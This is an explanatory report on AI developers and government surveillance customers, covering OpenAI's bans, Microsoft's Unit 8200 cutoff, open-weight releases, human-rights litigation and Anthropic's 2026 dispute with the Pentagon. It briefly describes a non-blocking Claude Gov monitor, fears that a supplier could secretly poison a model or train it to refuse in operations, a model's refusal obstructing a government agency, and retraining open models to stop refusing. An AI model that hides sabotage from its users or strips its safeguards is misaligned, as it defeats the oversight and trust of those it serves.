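Between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 40 networks involved in scams, hacking, propaganda or surveillance. A case study from October 2025 describes accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user, who may have been connecting from China through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), asked for help presenting a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that China has detained in large numbers. Others asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia.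 The model returned only public information, which answered neither question.

OpenAI's cases show that monitoring can catch people who describe their projects openly, but not how much misuse it prevented. OpenAI says the users asked for help with planning and publicity, not with the surveillance itself, and that it could not verify whether any government agency had used either tool. It calls the cases a limited snapshot, consistent with individuals using ChatGPT rather than whole institutions adopting it. An agency that wanted to scan millions of posts a day would have good reason to use a model that OpenAI can't monitor.

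These bans were also easy for OpenAI, which doesn't sell to China and so lost little by removing the users. The decision is harder when the user suspected of misuse is a government with a large contract.

### Cutting off service: Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In May, after reviewing its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that the military had used its cloud and AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

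After the August report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm and began a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions for a unit within the ministry but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

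Smith explained that Microsoft had looked only at its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, because its privacy commitments prevented it from reading the customer's content. He credited the *Guardian* with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. So the company had useful evidence in its files, but didn't examine it properly until journalists told it what to look for. Employees had also been protesting against the company's military contracts for months.

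Cutting off service is the strongest measure a host has, and Microsoft showed that a large company will sometimes use it against a government customer. But Microsoft acted late. According to the *Guardian*'s sources, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's. The withdrawal ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, and probably delayed the unit and cost it money, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

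### What the developer can't see or stop

Microsoft at least had its billing records. In some arrangements a developer has even less information.

Under zero data retention, software can still check each request as it passes through and block the worst ones, but the developer keeps no history of requests. It could learn almost nothing from a single request to summarise a post, but a great deal from ten thousand requests about members of one opposition party, if it still had them. It also has no record to check the story against if journalists later expose an abuse.

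Developers can see less of how their systems are used on classified networks, where the customer controls the computers and decides who has access. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon run its models on such networks. In its principles, OpenAI accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited", and proposes that government oversight officials have access instead, with audit logs and misuse detectors where the risk justifies them. Those officials work for the same government as the user, so the company has to rely more heavily on its contract. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, an essay by Dorsey, Schwarz and other scholars, criticises one reported clause of OpenAI's agreement, which bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon could weaken that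 limit by changing its own policy, and the same would be true of a surveillance clause written this way.

Contractors and cloud platforms can also make it harder for a developer to detect misuse. When Anthropic sells to US agencies through a reseller, the agency and its users must still follow the usage policy, but developers don't always receive information about how their systems are used. According to ConductAtlas, Meta says that it does not receive customers' inputs or outputs when they use its models through another company's hosting platform. The platform may be monitoring use, but the safeguard then depends on the platform's diligence.

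A developer loses almost all of these measures when it releases a model's weights openly. Meta's rules for Llama banned military use. But according to a Reuters report summarised by TweakTown, researchers from three Chinese institutions built a chatbot for military use on an early Llama model. Two of the institutions were under the People's Liberation Army's main research body. Meta could object, but it couldn't cut off the researchers' access by closing an account. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to stop refusing requests.

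Meta has since dropped many of the old licence's conditions. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced. This standard open-source licence does not restrict what people use the software for. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Meta designed the Glimmer models to run on a laptop. Hugging Face recommends local use for privacy, which benefits a lawyer or a dissident who doesn't want Meta to see her files, but also a police ministry. Meta has also promised to release the weights of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

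### Promises that companies withdrew

A company can change its own rules whenever it likes. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions to its policies since February 2021. The latest made the rules on police customers more explicit, but two larger changes made its policies less explicit.

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google kept a general commitment to international law and human rights. It still prohibits customers from tracking people without consent, but it no longer makes a specific promise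 about what it will build.

Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause development is evidence of how long voluntary commitments last, although it concerned the company's own development of dangerous models and was never a safeguard against a repressive customer. The company had promised to pause if it did not have adequate safeguards for a more powerful model. Its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Dorsey and colleagues describe the revision as a softening of the company's original guardrails. Within days, however, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop two of its usage limits, despite serious consequences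 for the company.

Both companies gave competition as a reason, arguing that one firm's restraint achieves little if others carry on. That argument applies equally to refusing a customer.

### If one supplier refuses, will another sell?

Suppose, for illustration, that a police ministry wants a tool for repression, five companies can supply it, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the ministry has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one seller. If the companies always make the same decision, that chance falls to 20 per cent.

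| Each company's chance of refusing | Ministry finds a seller if companies decide independently | Ministry finds a seller if they always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 5% |

If one of the five companies becomes certain to refuse while the others still refuse 80 per cent of the time, the ministry's chance of getting a system falls only from 67 to 59 per cent. To bring it down to 20 per cent without coordination, every company would have to refuse about 96 per cent of the time. If a single supplier always sells, or an open-weight model is good enough for the job, the chance is 100 per cent whatever the others do.

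This partly supports the companies' argument, but a lone refusal can still be useful. The calculation assumes that all suppliers are equally good and every sale is immediate. In practice, the second choice may be a worse model, and switching to it takes time. Colonel Kim's refusals in Seoul helped the lawmakers by delaying the troops, although the troops arrived in the end. A public refusal can also alert journalists, courts and other suppliers, and those suppliers may become less willing to sell.

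A common rule would do more than a company acting alone, because it makes suppliers decide alike. If the rule were a law, it could also bind a company that would otherwise withdraw its own promise. However, a bad common rule fails with every supplier at once. If each company refuses 80% of the time, an average of one in five is willing to sell, whether they decide separately or together. When they decide together, usually nobody sells, but there is a one-in-five chance that all of them do.

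The risk is greatest when the government buying a system also sets the rules for its use. If a government required every supplier to accept any use it considered lawful, it would be certain to find a seller, and the only remaining question would be who decides what is lawful. Dorsey and colleagues object to leaving that decision to either a state's executive branch or American AI companies.

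## Can a court make a developer pay for repression it made easier?

When a supplier sells to a repressive government, the victims may sue the supplier because the government itself is hard to sue. Under the rule of sovereign immunity, courts in other countries generally refuse to hear claims against it, and the persecutors may control the courts at home. The supplier often has money and an office in a country with working courts. But because the supplier did not arrest anyone itself, the victims need a legal rule that makes helpers liable.

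### What the victims must prove

Lawyers call that rule aiding and abetting. A claim has three elements:

1. Somebody else committed a wrong, such as torture or arbitrary detention.
2. The defendant gave substantial help.
3. The defendant had a guilty state of mind. Some courts require only that it knew it was helping with the wrong, while others require that it wanted the wrong to happen.

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western United States, draws on international trials since the Second World War to define the second element. Under its definition, any kind of help is enough if it had a substantial effect on the crime. Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, wanted a stricter test that counts help only if the helper "specifically directed" it towards the crime. The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia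 used that test in a 2013 case and rejected it the next year. The stricter test would protect almost anyone who sells a general-purpose product, since the developer of an ordinary language model, for example, doesn't aim it at anyone in particular.

The third element, the developer's state of mind, decides most cases about technology. Suppose a developer knows that a police ministry is using its model's summaries to arrest critics, and keeps supplying the model. The developer wants the subscription fee and doesn't care how the ministry uses the summaries. A court that requires only knowledge could hold the developer liable, but one that requires purpose would probably have to find it not liable, unless someone at the company had endorsed the arrests in writing.

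The argument for requiring purpose is that anyone who trades with a repressive state knows that some of the goods will serve repression, so a knowledge test could make ordinary trade too risky. The argument for requiring only knowledge is that a persecutor can rely on suppliers who are indifferent to its aims. American appeals courts have split on this question in human rights cases, with the Second and Fourth Circuits requiring purpose and the Eleventh requiring knowledge. The Ninth Circuit deepened the split by choosing knowledge, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed*.

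### Twitter v. Taamneh

The US Supreme Court has considered how far a general service is liable for what its users do, though in a case about terrorism. A member of the Islamic State (ISIS) killed a man named Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets American victims of international terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". On 18 May 2023 the justices unanimously rejected the claim. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), they read the statute as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

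The Supreme Court (2023) started from a test that an appeals court had devised in a suit against a burglar's partner who kept his accounts, and adapted it because worldwide platforms are so unlike that household. The test has limits that matter for AI developers, since it excludes passive bystanders and people who merely deliver mail that happens to help criminals. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) says the family's claim failed because the platforms were open to everyone and their recommendation software treated ISIS posts like any others. At most, the companies had failed to stop ISIS from using the platforms.

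A developer with millions of customers could make the same defence. If a police ministry is one account among many and gets the same service as everyone else, the developer looks a good deal like the postal service. The comparison is weaker if the ministry arrests people on the basis of a model's summaries, because it is then using the model to commit the wrong that the victims complain of. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, the attacker did not use the platforms in connection with the shooting.

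The Court also treated help and knowledge as partly interchangeable, a rule that Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, describes as a trade-off in which less substantial help requires more knowledge of the wrong, and the reverse. A developer that leaves an ordinary subscription running gives fairly weak help, so the victims would need strong proof that it knew about the arrests. Both the help and the knowledge are strong if the developer sends engineers to improve the summaries after reading about the arrests, or if it builds a tool to pick out members of a minority.

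*Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute, and its definition helps victims of political repression only if another law lets them sue. Cisco's case depended on whether such a law existed.

### Cisco and the persecution of Falun Gong

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) sets out serious allegations against Cisco, taken from the plaintiffs' complaint. In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party outlawed Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, and began a campaign against its members that included detention and torture. According to the complaint, the party wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track them online, but Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build it. Cisco competed for the work. Its chief executive met China's president, and the company called Falun Gong members "viruses" in internal files and promoted its products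 as useful for the campaign in brochures in China.

According to the complaint, the party chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later awarded it contracts to develop the system. Engineers working from the United States built software that recognised patterns of Falun Gong activity, identified individual users and passed the results to the authorities. A later system combined video cameras with facial recognition to find members at protests. Officials used the system's information about victims' families to pressure the victims into renouncing their beliefs. If these allegations are true, Cisco might have met even the purpose test. But the claims have never gone to trial, because the parties spent 15 years arguing over whether the victims could sue.

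They sued in 2011 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2023. Cisco had argued that it was entitled to rely on American export rules, which required licences for police batons, whips, helmets and shields but not for networking equipment. The appeals judges replied that rules which don't cover a product can't protect its seller from liability under other laws. Regulators' lists of dangerous goods will often omit new technologies, and liability is one way to cover them.

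On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. A plaintiff needs a court with power to hear the case and a legal right to bring the claim, called a cause of action. The 1789 statute provides only the court's power to hear the case. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Court had said that judges could, with great caution, create causes of action for violations of well-defined international norms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion ended that power. She reasoned that these cases always risk harming foreign relations, and that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide who may sue. The majority left alone the three kinds of claim that lawyers recognised in the 18th century, which concern ambassadors, safe conducts and piracy. She concluded that since judges can't create a claim for persecution, there can be no claim for helping with it.

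One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the act doesn't cover people who only help a torturer. Barrett read "subjects" to require a direct causal link between torturer and victim. Sotomayor, the only dissenter on this point, gave the example of an informant who gives a torturer sensitive information to exploit the victim's weaknesses. Her example fits software well, but the majority's reading excludes such help.

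Barrett's foreign relations argument is the weaker of her two, at least on these facts. As Sotomayor pointed out, Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China, which had objected to an earlier suit against its own officials, filed nothing in this one. But the executive branch supported Cisco, and one appeals judge had warned that the victims could win only by proving that the Chinese Communist Party and China's security ministry had broken international law. Any claim that a supplier aided a foreign state's repression requires similar proof. Her other argument, that Congress should decide, applies even when no foreign government objects, and Congress could answer it by passing a statute.

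The majority also relied on the fact that the Supreme Court itself had never created a claim under *Sosa*. Lower courts had, however. Sotomayor cites a study that counted 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Barrett acknowledges that plaintiffs had obtained large settlements in others. Companies therefore faced a real threat, although most plaintiffs lost.

Cisco (2025) had also asked the justices to decide whether a helper is liable for knowingly assisting a wrongdoer or must also share the wrongdoer's purpose. They didn't decide, and under the 1789 statute the answer no longer matters, because the victims would lose even if they could prove that Cisco wanted the persecution to succeed. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) interprets the decision as effectively overruling *Sosa*. David Scheffer, a former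 US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the victims, criticised the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026).

Mondaq's *The End Of The ATS Road* (2026) lists state law, foreign law and federal statutes on terrorism and human trafficking as remaining legal routes, each with its own limits. For example, victims of a foreign police force might sue for false imprisonment in a state court, but they would have to persuade its judges to apply state law to arrests made abroad.

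### France's case against Amesys and Nexa

French prosecutors and judges have treated surveillance sales as a possible crime. Their case covers surveillance technology that Amesys supplied to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and a 2014 contract between its successor, Nexa Technologies, and Egypt. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, the Paris prosecutor's office found insufficient grounds for an investigation in March 2012, but an investigating judge opened one two months later. An appeal court let it proceed in January 2013, and five Libyan victims joined that month as civil parties, a status that gives victims a formal role in a French criminal case.

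The investigation grew after the magazine *Télérama* exposed the Egyptian contract. In November 2017, FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, and a French partner filed a complaint, relying on French courts' power to judge certain crimes committed abroad. In June 2021 the judges charged four executives of the two companies, according to FIDH's *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* (2021). The charges were complicity in torture in Libya, and complicity in torture and enforced disappearance in Egypt. In November 2022 the Paris appeal court confirmed the charges against Amesys and its executives and cancelled those against two employees, according to FIDH's *France* (2022). The court also ordered the investigation to continue, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

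These charges are a stage in the investigation, not a finding of guilt. More than ten years after the first judge took the case, it still hadn't reached trial. But the French route has advantages over the American one, because victims don't need Congress to give them a right to sue and an official with legal powers gathers the evidence.

People who sue over surveillance have serious difficulty getting evidence, because the best proof is usually in the files of the agency that spied on them. In the Libyan investigation, dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light in March 2016, more than four years after his death. They reportedly showed how the regime had used Amesys's technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. Investigators are unlikely to get similar files from a government that is still in power.

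### WhatsApp v. NSO

A plaintiff with its own evidence has done better. In 2019 WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that its work for foreign states entitled it to their sovereign immunity. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 because NSO is a private company, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

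In December 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, held NSO liable for computer hacking and breach of contract. She also penalised it for failing to hand over evidence, including its source code. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive award to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

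The compensation was small because it covered WhatsApp's costs from the attack, not the harm surveillance did to the journalists and activists whose phones were among the targets. The injunction probably matters more, since it forbids something NSO's business depends on. The case offers AI developers only limited guidance because NSO lost for its own break-in, not for helping a government with repression. A developer whose agents broke into phones for a police ministry would be in a similar position, but one that summarised messages the ministry already had would not.

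### When the victims' own government is the customer

American victims of American surveillance face different obstacles. The US government is immune from suit unless it has consented, and a contractor working for it may have a defence of its own. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter, the Supreme Court protected manufacturers from claims about a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A developer that trained a model to an intelligence agency's specifications could try the same defence. The defence fits an off-the-shelf model less well, because the agency specified little.

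The government can also ask a court to dismiss a suit against a private company on the grounds that a trial would expose state secrets. Five men who said the CIA had secretly flown them abroad for torture sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for planning the flights. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the suit, accepting the government's argument that the case couldn't go ahead without risking secrets.

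Former detainees in Iraq won a judgment against CACI, a US military contractor, for conspiracy in their mistreatment. In July 2026, CACI asked the appeals court to throw it out, arguing that the Cisco decision had removed the trial court's power to hear the case (CACI, 2026). Whatever the merits of that argument, a ruling about exports to China can matter for US government contractors.

Congress can go further and cancel liability retroactively. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the warrants that federal law normally required, and telephone companies helped. After the press revealed the programme in December 2005, customers sued AT&T and other companies, and in 2006 a judge refused to dismiss the leading case on state-secrets grounds.

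In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified, with enough supporting evidence, that the company had acted on a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge then dismissed dozens of suits without deciding whether the programme had been lawful. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

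There is a fair argument for the immunity Congress granted. A phone company can't easily check whether a secret programme is legal, and if it must pay damages for believing the attorney general, it may refuse to help in a real emergency. But the companies were protected by a written assurance from the same executive branch that was breaking its usual rules. An AI developer asked to help with domestic surveillance would have reason to expect similar treatment, so fear of damages restrains a developer less when the customer is its own government. That fear still has some force, because the phone companies spent more than two years in court and Congress had to vote publicly on the immunity. The immunity did nothing for a company that refused to help, and Anthropic's lawsuits against the US government concern punishment for refusing.

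### What newer statutes add

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) turns part of the UN Guiding Principles into binding law. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains and to act on what they find. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. They also agreed to postpone the duties until 2029 and to remove the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so victims would have to rely on each country's own law.

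For AI, the directive's original definitions are a bigger problem than the amendments. Beyond its suppliers, a company must examine only the partners that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. It does not have to examine how a police ministry uses its model, although under the Guiding Principles it should. Specialist surveillance vendors are also usually far below the directive's size threshold.

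California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the strongest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties. But the Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause large numbers of deaths or injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Using a model to read critics' messages, then arresting them one at a time, wouldn't qualify. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity.

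## What happened when an AI company refused its own government's terms?

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military but barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its limits, and in February 2026 Anthropic finally refused. The government then declared it a danger to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts. One held that the government had unlawfully punished it for speaking out, while the other upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems.

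### A contract with two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A Pentagon security agency had spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it to support Top Secret projects.

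The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these prohibitions only through its contract. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model it had delivered. A monitor in Claude Gov scored the risk of each prompt, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

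In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government customer use a system for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to the Pentagon. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough to do the job safely, and that a mistake could be grave. In a public essay in January, he linked both uses to the danger of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier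 if it didn't want Claude on these terms.

### The Pentagon's reasons

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for buying AI services. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether existing law and the Pentagon's stated intentions were enough, or whether the supplier should also have a contractual promise, rather than about a known surveillance programme.

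Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a serious practical objection, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. But the objection concerned exceptions to the two limits, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

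Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin's account does not identify the operation, and the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality or its morality. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

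The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If US forces used Claude there and in the Venezuela raid, as reported, Anthropic's two limits allowed a good deal of combat work.

### The break in February and March 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's products endanger federal systems, and it bars them from covered contracts. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act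 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the Act would treat the company as essential to national security.

Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company and that no business working with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

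On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

| Government action | Whom it covered | Result after the rulings of August and September 2026 |
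|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any company doing business with the military, even on unrelated work | Lin blocked it; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national-security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | The appeals court in Washington upheld it |

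### Judge Lin's ruling under section 3252

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. Its challenge to the section 4713 designation went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and Lin dealt with the other three actions. On 26 March she suspended them while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. No trial was needed because the facts that mattered were not in dispute.

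Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when there is a risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Michael had argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms met this definition because they amounted to an operational veto. Lin disagreed because Congress wrote the statute to guard against covert acts, such as a foreign intelligence service hiding malicious code in a component, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that asking probing questions or insisting on particular terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

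The government's factual case also changed as the lawsuit went on. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it could not access a delivered model, that a delivered model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to rebut this. It then argued that its true concern was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, rather than live access. Lin observed that many software suppliers could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed from them in having questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal.

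She also found procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and Hegseth's letters contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

The government argued that ending its own contracts would not be enough because Claude also reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products. This is a real difficulty for any customer trying to drop a supplier. Lin answered that Michael's memo had never mentioned the problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

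Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, thought Lin had undervalued the Pentagon's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that the supplier of a critical system was reserving control over lawful military uses. But Lin did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and she wrote that it was free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using Claude.

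### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under section 4713

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

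On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing the opinion and Rao joining it. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, is worded more broadly than section 3252 and covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas read "manipulate" as not necessarily implying bad intent, so the question is what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks.

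The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but held that section 4713 did not require one.

The judges saw Anthropic's power over the model differently. Lin described the two limits as purely contractual and impossible for Anthropic to enforce by technical means. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a defence system that might "fail to engage". Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic can't change a model already running on a military network but does decide how to train the next one before handing it over.

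That power matters less if the Pentagon would notice a new refusal during testing. The government gave Lin no evidence that its tests would miss one, and it did not contest that it controls when a new model goes into use. The refusal it cited most often in her court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that a trained restriction can get in a government user's way, but not that a refusal could stay hidden in a model the Pentagon had tested.

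### Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. "Or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and courts often interpret such a closing phrase in light of the items before it. She read it as covering only manipulation meant to subvert or deceive. Congress passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, she wrote, and a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not that kind of threat. Under the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces terms the secretary dislikes could have to give way or be designated a security threat.

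The literal meaning of "manipulate" and the phrase "any person" support the majority's reading. Henderson's reading better explains why the list includes "maliciously", since a ban on all manipulation would already cover the malicious kind. The majority's reading is also weakened by its breadth. National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or one that sends out updates. Almost every modern supplier can do one or the other, so the definition would exclude very few of them. The remaining protection would be the requirement that a designation be necessary for national security, and courts defer heavily to the secretary on that question.

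### Did the Pentagon retaliate?

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the difference between the statutes can't explain. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same regardless of the speech.

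Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in a memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work.

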